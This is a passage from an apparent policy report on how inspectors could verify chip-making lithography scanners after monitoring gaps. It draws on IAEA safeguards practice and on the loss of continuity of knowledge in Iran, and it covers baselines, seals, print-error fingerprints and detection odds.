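The estimates could also be too short. They allow eight weeks from an EUV scanner's arrival in crates to its first exposure, but Rapidus took 14 weeks. At that pace, moving an EUV scanner to another site takes 170 days, and a nine-month gap leaves 100 days for printing. An inspector should still use the shorter time, because Rapidus was building a fab around the machine and because an overestimate could lead the inspector to declare a gap harmless when it wasn't.

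### What a state can do before the gap

All these durations assume a well-prepared state. If its building, crew and tools are not ready when the gap opens, it needs p days to prepare them. It can do so while the crew dismantles the scanner, so the time before the first product wafer becomes

$T = \max(a, p) + b + c$

If a state does not expect an inspection gap, the surprise gives a lot of protection against a hidden EUV scanner but rather little against a hidden immersion scanner. If p is 550 days, roughly what Intel needed for its Irish building, an EUV scanner would take 657 days to reach production, so it would produce no wafers during an unexpected nine-month gap. For an immersion scanner, the state might need only a month to clear a bay in an older fab and make the tools. The scanner would then reach production in 67 days, leaving 203 days of printing in the same gap.

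Preparation can also shorten c. A fab needs masks matched to the way a particular scanner prints, and it usually makes them late. SemiAnalysis reports that it traditionally takes many months to get from accepting a scanner to running a pilot line, and that Intel and ASML cut this to almost nothing on a High-NA machine by having the masks ready in time. A state could do the same, and could develop its coating and etching recipes on another scanner of the same model. It could also process wafers up to the layer that needs the relocated scanner and store them in sealed pods.

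The physical work has to wait for the inspection gap to open, because until then the scanner is on camera in its declared bay. Inspectors would notice if anyone drained its pipes, lifted out its optics or shipped its main body early. After the move, the crew still has to connect and calibrate this particular machine. Companies that aren't under observation can spread the work out. Temsamani writes in *First EUV machine arrives at Intel’s Fab 34 plant in Ireland* that Intel's scanner had been travelling in parts since the previous December, so its transport took about four months.

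How much a state could do during a gap therefore depends partly on what caused it. A government that plans to expel inspectors can wait until the scanner's new building is finished, but one surprised by a pandemic has no time to pour a pedestal in advance. Inspectors should use the prepared durations unless they have good reason to think the state was caught unprepared.

### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

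The IAEA has long used a similar calculation. It estimates the conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon, and aims to detect a diversion within roughly that time. Its 2001 safeguards glossary gives these goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
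| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency also assumes that the state is fully prepared, meaning that the conversion plant already exists, engineers have practised with dummy parts, and the rest of the weapon is built and tested. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps these assumptions and the same conversion times. This is a good precedent for using the prepared durations for scanners.

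The goals only roughly match the conversion times. A state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days, and the one-month goal would allow nearly three more weeks before detection. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which gives inspectors some extra time, but the goal also reflects what an inspectorate can afford. The agency may accept longer intervals if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared materials or activities. For scanners, the equivalent would be good evidence that the state has no undeclared fab able to receive one.

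Applying the rule to scanners means checking each one at intervals no longer than a + b + c:

| Scanner, moved to another site | Longest interval | If durations are halved | Nearest IAEA goal below the longest interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | 44 days | 22 days | One month |
| Low-NA EUV | 128 days | 64 days | Three months |

Monthly checks on immersion scanners and quarterly checks on EUV scanners would therefore follow nuclear practice fairly closely. They would also come before a scanner moved next door could begin production, which takes 36 days for immersion and 105 days for EUV. If these durations are really half as long, both intervals are too long. A yearly check would be far too late for either type.

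These intervals only ensure that inspectors discover the scanner is missing before it prints product. To catch the removal before the scanner leaves the building, inspectors would have to check at least every *a* days, which means weekly for an immersion scanner. At that frequency, a permanent camera or a resident inspector would probably be cheaper than visits.

Late discovery is less serious for a scanner than for weapons material in that finding the scanner is still useful. A hidden scanner goes on printing for years, and every month cut from that time reduces the harm, whereas detection can't prevent a bomb that a state already has. But late discovery can also be worse for a scanner, because the amount it could produce has no fixed limit. When uranium is diverted, inspectors know roughly how much is missing and how many weapons it could make.

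### Several short gaps

Suppose cameras at a fab fail for two weeks, come back for two weeks, then fail for another two. If an inspector examines the scanner after the first failure and the cameras then cover its bay, the state has two separate gaps of 14 days. An EUV scanner could not leave for another site during either gap, and an immersion scanner that left during the first would be missing when the inspector checked.

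If nobody examines that scanner and the working cameras don't cover its bay, the count of days doesn't restart between the two failures. G is then 42 days, two days less than an immersion scanner needs to start printing at another site. The days between the failures count because the crew could have kept working then. The failures alone add up to 28 days.

Inspectors with several hundred scanners to check might examine a random fifth of them after each gap. The chance that a given scanner escapes k visits in a row is

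$E = 0.8^k$

so after four visits there is a 41% chance that nobody has checked it. With visits a month apart, it has by then gone about four months unverified, and even an EUV scanner would be close to production. A 20% sample still deters a state from removing many scanners, since someone would probably notice one of them. It says little about where any single scanner is.

The timing of visits to different fabs also matters. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes borrowing material from another facility to replace what is missing during an inspection. A crew could move an immersion scanner and have it exposing wafers at another fab in 23 days, or 15 if that fab is next door. If inspectors visit the two fabs a month apart, they could count one machine twice, provided its labels and records had also been changed. Visiting all the fabs in a region within two weeks would rule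 this out if moves take as long as assumed here.

The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, which happens all at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up. In a fab, protracted diversion might mean removing a stage during one gap and a lens during the next, replacing each with a spare and recording the work as a repair. Checking that the scanner is present and working would not catch this. An inspection also doesn't undo preparation, so a state that measured the lifting points and made the frames during its first gap will be able to move the scanner faster in the second.

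### Combining several chances of detection

Time limits what a state could have done, but inspectors may also have evidence of what it did. If several sources each have some chance of revealing a move, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_n)$

If the guards' log at the gate, the toll and police records from the road, and the company's freight records each have a 50% chance of showing the move, the formula gives an 87.5% chance that at least one of them will. When the IAEA plans its sampling, it treats 90% as a high detection probability and 20% as a low one, so three mediocre sources together would appear to come close to the high level.

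The gate log, road records and freight papers don't fail independently, because one state controls all three. Suppose that companies acting without their government carry out half of all hidden moves. In those cases the state's records are accurate, and all three show the truck. The government organises the other half, and its officials remove the truck from all three. Each source then detects half of the moves, but it is the same half, so using all three still gives only a 50% chance of detection. The chance of detecting a move organised by the government, which is the case a treaty most needs to catch, is zero.

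A better estimate keeps the state's sources apart from those outside its control. If s is the chance that the state suppresses all its own sources, p stands for each of those sources when they are honest, and q for each outside source, then

$P = 1 - \left[ s + (1 - s) \prod (1 - p_i) \right] \prod (1 - q_j)$

If the government is certain to have organised the move, s is 1 and only the outside sources count. Suppose satellite images have a 5% chance of revealing the move, and ASML has a 60% chance of noticing that an EUV scanner has gone offline and telling the inspectorate. Together they give a 62% chance of detection. Both input numbers are invented. ASML has publicly claimed to notice lost connections only for its EUV machines. Without ASML, the chance of detection drops to 5%, and adding a tenth set of state records would not raise it.

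Even outside sources can share a weakness. An owner who can fake a scanner's connection to ASML may also be able to fake the usage records an inspector asks for. Nuclear inspections had a similar problem for years. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker notes that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before producing a weapon. More measurements at the declared sites would not have helped, because the undeclared work was happening elsewhere.

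Extra sources also produce extra false alarms. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm from a statistical test at 5% or less. At a rate of 5% per scanner, inspectors checking 300 scanners would have to clear up about 15 false alarms in every round, even if no machine had moved.

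## What to record before a gap and check after it

Inspectors can resolve an alarm only if they know what the scanner was like before the gap. A cracked seal or a new serial number on a laser may have an ordinary cause, and a machine that looks slightly out of place may have been there all along. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that inspectors can confirm the right AI chips are present only if they have a record of which ones should be there.

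The IAEA's experience in Iran is the best guide to what happens when such a record breaks off.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled rotor tube. Some designs join several tubes with flexible bellows. Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made tubes and bellows as well as the plants that ran the finished machines. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then abandoned its commitments in stages, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether.

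The cameras kept running at first. Iran let the IAEA service them every three months but kept the recordings in Iran under seal, and the agency would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. This arrangement could have kept the record continuous through a political dispute, as long as the recordings survived. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment, and the agency lost part of the data. Replacement cameras were not installed until December. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), it was uncertain whether the workshop had produced anything in between.

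After the IAEA's board censured Iran, Iran told the agency in June 2022 to remove monitoring equipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a Washington research group. Inspectors removed 27 cameras and two other instruments. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall everything within three to four weeks, but Iran didn't allow this.

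By September, the IAEA could no longer establish how many tubes, bellows and assembled rotors Iran had made or had in stock, whether they matched the designs that the deal allowed, or whether the spare centrifuges in storage were still there. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and could count the machines installed in them, but they didn't know how many more existed.

In November 2022, the IAEA explained how it would rebuild a baseline if Iran returned to the deal. Inspectors would compare the sealed recordings with Iran's declarations to confirm that the recordings were complete and accurate. Iran would hand over all related records, which the agency would check through extra inspections. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the video alone covered about 1.5 years, or about 40 camera-years if all 27 cameras ran throughout. The agency still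 expected considerable difficulty with the five months when no camera was running. It could eventually set a new baseline, but the longer the gap lasted, the less certain that baseline would be.

A new baseline records what exists on the day of the count but can't recover what happened before it. By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and their parts and would not be able to restore it, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

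### After the strikes

Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025. At the time, Iran's enrichment plants held over 20,000 centrifuges. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium as well. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement ten weeks later.

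The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA could give no information on how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was making more, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access to find out what was still inside, but Iran did not grant it.

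The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, records no progress. Inspectors can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or of about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since the first strikes, they have visited only the Bushehr power plant. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan.

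Hürriyet Daily News reported that the IAEA had suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access in an interview until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

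### Why scanners are easier to find again

Scanner inspectors would start from a better position than the inspectors who monitored Iran's centrifuges, mainly because the manufacturer, ASML, has a serial number for every scanner it has sold. Iran built its own centrifuges, so once monitoring of the workshops ended, nobody outside Iran knew how many to look for. After a gap in scanner monitoring, inspectors may not know where a scanner is, but they would know that it exists, and they could rebuild the inventory by finding every machine on ASML's list.

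Each scanner also has its own calibration and takes several trucks to move, while centrifuges of one type are interchangeable and fairly small. And there are far fewer scanners. China has 343 imported immersion scanners by the CTS estimate, about one for every 60 centrifuges that Iran had installed.

Small numbers also make each loss more serious. One scanner is 0.3% of that fleet, while one centrifuge was 0.005% of Iran's. It is also harder to reconstruct how a scanner was used. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out and check that the amounts balance. A scanner leaves no comparable material behind, and the chips may be in another country within weeks.

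An outside list loses its advantage when a state makes its own scanners, as China has begun to do. Inspectors would then need to monitor the optics and stage factories from the start. Otherwise they could lose track of how many parts had been made, as the IAEA did with Iran's centrifuge rotor tubes.

In early 2022 Iran carried out a declared move of the machines that made centrifuge parts, from Karaj to Natanz. It told the IAEA on 4 April that the transfer was complete, and inspectors confirmed the same day that the machines weren't running, according to an Iranian official quoted by the state broadcaster Press TV (2022). The IAEA (2022) reported that it finished installing cameras on 12 April and that Iran said operations would start the next day. A scanner agreement could copy this sequence but should require notice before the crew starts dismantling the scanner.

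### The record to make while access is good

Inspectors should make the full record on their first visit, when the host is still cooperating.

| Record | How to make it | What it could show later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial numbers of the frame and main modules | Photograph the plates and compare them with ASML's list | Whether someone has replaced a module |
| Position on the pedestal | Survey targets on each module against marks in the pedestal and the building's columns | Whether someone has lifted the machine |
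| Bolts, floor and connections | Close-up photographs, with seals across chosen joints | Whether someone has opened those joints or dragged a load across the floor |
| Calibration constants | Copy the file and seal it | Whether someone has recalibrated the scanner |
| Errors of the optics and stages | Readings from the scanner's own sensors, compared with printed wafers | Whether the optics are the same, and whether someone has rebuilt the stages |
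| Exposure and light-source pulse counters | Read both on the same day | How much someone has used the scanner |
| Utility use | Several weeks of readings for power, cooling water and, for EUV, hydrogen | Long shutdowns |
| Reference wafers | Print them under observation with the inspectors' own mask | The same errors, without relying on stored data |

The survey can be done with instruments that are easy to buy, such as a laser tracker, which can locate a target to about 0.05 mm over a few metres. If a crew removed the scanner and lowered it back onto the same guide pins, some modules might land 0.2 mm from their old positions, which the tracker would detect. A crew with its own tracker could measure the positions before the move and restore them afterwards, so the survey would catch a hurried crew more reliably than a careful one.

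Seals work best on joints that a crew has to open to move the scanner but not for ordinary maintenance, such as those between the frame and the pedestal. A drop of clear lacquer containing glitter dries into a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce, and inspectors need only a photograph to check it. The lacquer has to stay well away from the vacuum chambers of an EUV scanner because its vapour could harm the mirrors.

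A battery-powered motion logger would cover some of the time when nobody is watching. It would work like the relocation detectors on machine tools, but it would only record movement and wouldn't lock the scanner. If a state let the loggers stay when it sent the inspectors home, they could keep recording while the inspectors were away.

The loss of data at Karaj is a good reason to keep a copy outside the host country. Each side could hold a set of reference wafers and an encrypted copy of the data that needs both sides' keys to open. Inspectors should also keep a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so they can check that a file is the original. They would still need a second copy of the file in case someone destroys the first.

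Parts of the record go out of date whenever engineers service the scanner, so inspectors have to update those parts after each major service. Otherwise, the baseline could already be wrong when a gap begins.

### How far print errors identify a scanner

Engineers measure the distortions of two scanners when they match them. They call the part of the error that repeats on every wafer the machine's fingerprint, and it could help an inspector check whether a scanner is the one that was there before.

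Inspectors would print a grid of marks and measure where each one landed, as a crew does during calibration. Errors that repeat in every exposed field come from the optics or the mask, while errors that vary across the wafer come mostly from the stages or the wafer itself. Inspectors should use the same mask before and after the gap, because the mask has its own errors. The scanner shrinks the mask's image by a factor of four, so a mark 2 nm out of place on the mask prints 0.5 nm out of place on the wafer. They should also record the errors separately for each of the scanner's two wafer chucks.

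To compare the two visits, inspectors could calculate

$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (a_i - b_i)^2}$

where aᵢ is the repeating error at point i before the gap, bᵢ the error there afterwards and m the number of points that vary independently. Neighbouring points tend to err together, so a thousand printed marks may contain only 20 or so independent values.

Maas and colleagues charted the matched-machine overlay of each NXE:3600D separately, with best results of 0.6 to 0.8 nm. If these figures cover three standard deviations, as is usual, the typical error at one point is about 0.25 nm. If scanners differ from each other by that much, and each one's measured pattern varies by 0.1 nm between visits, D would average about 0.14 nm for the same scanner and 0.38 nm for a different one.

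With 20 independent values and normally distributed errors, a limit of 0.2 nm would wrongly reject about one genuine scanner in 200 and pass about one wrong scanner in 1,700. A pass is good but not conclusive evidence, because a host state with 342 other scanners would have nearly a one in five chance of owning one that also passes. To use it as a substitute, the host would also have to match the serial numbers and seals.

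If drift and servicing change the pattern by 0.25 nm instead of 0.1 nm, D averages 0.35 nm for the same scanner and 0.5 nm for a different one, and the test is no longer reliable. Immersion scanners have looser matching limits, so they may differ more from one another and be easier to tell apart. None of these inputs comes from an identification trial. The parties to an agreement could run one by measuring ten scanners of the same model, letting ASML service some of them, and asking a laboratory to match the wafers to the machines three months later.

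Inspectors would learn more from comparing the optics' errors and the stages' errors separately than from a single score. A move should leave the pattern of the optics' errors mostly intact but change the pattern of the stages' errors.

| Optics pattern | Stage pattern | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | The same scanner, probably not taken apart |
| Same | Different | The same optics, in a machine that someone has recalibrated or rebuilt |
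| Different | Same | New or readjusted optics in the same machine |
| Different | Different | Another scanner, or a major overhaul |

A host's engineers could interfere with the test by using a scanner's built-in corrections to reproduce the smoother part of another machine's pattern. Inspectors would have to subtract everything the scanner can correct and compare the remaining irregularities. These are harder to fake but smaller, so inspectors would need more precise measurements.

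### From a glance into the bay to a search of the records

On their return, inspectors should begin with the quickest check, since an empty bay makes the others unnecessary.

Inspectors who can enter the cleanroom can confirm in minutes that a scanner is there. After the case of the replica servers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the company's representatives, testing that equipment works and examining labels for tampering. To show that a scanner works, the host could load a blank wafer and expose it while the inspectors watch. If a pandemic prevents travel, a video tour directed by the inspectors is better than no check. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald rate such tours as moderately effective and visits as highly effective, and they warn that a host could stage the scene or use AI to create a false feed.

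After a gap, inspectors can check that a scanner is the same one by reading the serial numbers on its plates and in its software, which takes an hour or two. A host could swap the plates and edit the software, so inspectors should also check that the numbers agree across every module and with ASML's records. A test print would add a day or more, mostly for measuring the wafers, so inspectors could save it for scanners whose other evidence is inconsistent.

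To check whether the scanner was moved during the gap, inspectors would repeat the survey and compare the seals with their photographs, which might take a day. They would also read the motion logger and look for fresh sealant, new pipe joints and wheel marks on the floor. If the gap was too short for a crew to take the scanner away and bring it back, inspectors can skip most of these checks and concentrate on missing modules.

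Checking whether the scanner has been used can take weeks, because its counters are only useful when compared with the fab's production records. Maas and colleagues report that 51 low-NA scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, or about 1,400 a day. At that rate, a scanner's counter should rise by about 370,000 over a nine-month gap. If the scanner spent most of those months on a round trip to another site, it would have had 42 days for printing, by the earlier estimate, and could have added only about 58,000. Even at 2,900 a day, the best weekly average Maas and colleagues give, it would have added 122,000.

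A host could hide the difference by raising the exposure counter, but it would then have to explain 310,000 exposures that never happened, or about 15,500 wafers at 20 exposures each. The pulse counter would also have to match. In a scanner that handles 160 wafers an hour, a light source that fires 50,000 times a second can produce at most 1.1 million pulses per wafer. A higher ratio would mean that the source had fired for something the exposure counter didn't record.

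Ten teams could check 343 scanners for presence and serial number in four days, plus travel, if each team checked ten a day. This is fast enough to stop a host from showing one machine at two fabs. At two days per scanner, the full set of checks would take the same teams about 14 working weeks. Inspectors would count every scanner first, then fully examine only the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

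### Innocent explanations

Most discrepancies will have dull causes.

| Cause | What inspectors would find | What would support the explanation | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing | Opened panels, a new calibration, some days without power | A supplier's service report; unbroken seals at the pedestal | Broken seals on joints that the job didn't involve |
| Upgrade | New parts and software, higher speed, changed print errors | The supplier's delivery record; the old parts still on site | No supplier record, or a scanner that is no better than before |
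| Module replacement | One new serial number, with changes only in the errors linked to that module | Signs of failure in earlier data; the old module, available for inspection | A missing old module, particularly the projection optics |
| Earthquake | Shifted survey targets, shocks in the motion logger, a new calibration | Public earthquake data; similar shifts in neighbouring machines on the same day | Only one machine in the row has shifted |

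If one scanner in 50 needs legitimate work at its pedestal during a gap, a fleet of 343 will produce about seven broken seals. If a crew secretly removed and returned another scanner, it would add an eighth. An inspector couldn't identify that scanner from the seals alone, but could if the supplier had service reports explaining the other seven.

If ASML's servicing in China ends, those reports will come from Chinese firms, and inspectors will have to rely more on the physical evidence. In either case, it would help to require the host to keep every large module it removes until inspectors have seen it. This rule would also make it harder to remove a scanner piece by piece while claiming to repair it.

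### What the host could alter, and what it would want to hide

The host controls the power meters, the production database and the scanner's logs, so it could change all of them. Keeping the changes consistent would be harder, particularly if the host didn't know which days or wafers inspectors would ask about. Faking seals and surveyed positions would require physical work. The host can't alter the wafers and data that inspectors have taken home, but it can tamper with the new test, so inspectors have to bring their own marked wafers and watch them throughout the exposure. They should also measure the wafers in a laboratory outside the country, because the host could adjust its own measuring tool.

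Even a truthful host would have reasons to object. Exposure counts reveal how much a fab produces, and photographs show how it arranges its machines. Overlay data reveal how well it runs them, which is valuable information for a competitor. Some of the calibration data may also be ASML trade secrets that the fab has no right to share. Reference wafers are less of a problem because they carry the inspectors' test pattern and nothing from a real chip.

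A comparison device could keep most of the rest private. Both sides would examine a simple computer that takes in the old and new measurements, calculates D and displays only "match" or "no match". For the counters, it could report whether exposures and wafers agree to within a few percent without showing either number. The host would have to trust that the device doesn't leak data, and the inspectors would have to trust that it doesn't always display "match".

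The host may also worry about where the information ends up. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the IAEA to stress that the agency had to keep its findings confidential, Daily Excelsior reports. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, according to The Business Times. A register that lists the bay number of every advanced scanner would help a saboteur, so the inspectorate should store the bay numbers separately and let very few people see them.

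### What inspectors may conclude

The IAEA has said that it can't rule out that Iran diverted its uranium, but it hasn't said that Iran did. In the table below, "lost" likewise means that inspectors can't rule out cheating, not that they have found it. "Partly restored" means that inspectors know what is there now but can't account for everything that happened during the gap.

| Finding | Continuity of knowledge | Next step |
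| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial numbers, seals and position unchanged; counters agree with the fab's production | Restored | Restart the cameras and keep the old baseline |
| Serial numbers, seals and position unchanged; no reliable record of use | Restored for location, lost for use | Request wafer records and assume the highest possible output until they arrive |
| Seals broken; an outside supplier confirms the work; print errors match | Partly restored | Record a new baseline and return within a month |
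| Seals broken without outside confirmation; the optics match | Partly restored: the right scanner is there but may have been away | Inspect fabs that could have housed it, and examine its counters in full |
| One module replaced; the old one is available | Partly restored | Verify both modules, seal the old one and update the baseline |
| One module replaced; the old one is missing | Lost for that module | Treat it as an undeclared part and look for it in other fabs |
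| The right scanner, in another bay of the declared fab | Partly restored | Ask for the reason and the dates, then record a new baseline |
| Serial numbers match, but both error patterns differ and nobody has a record of an overhaul | Lost | Treat the original as missing while the manufacturer examines the machine |
| Empty bay | Lost | Demand to see the scanner at once, and calculate the earliest date it could print |
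| Host refuses access | Lost | Keep any gate post running and propose a gradual return, starting with serial numbers |
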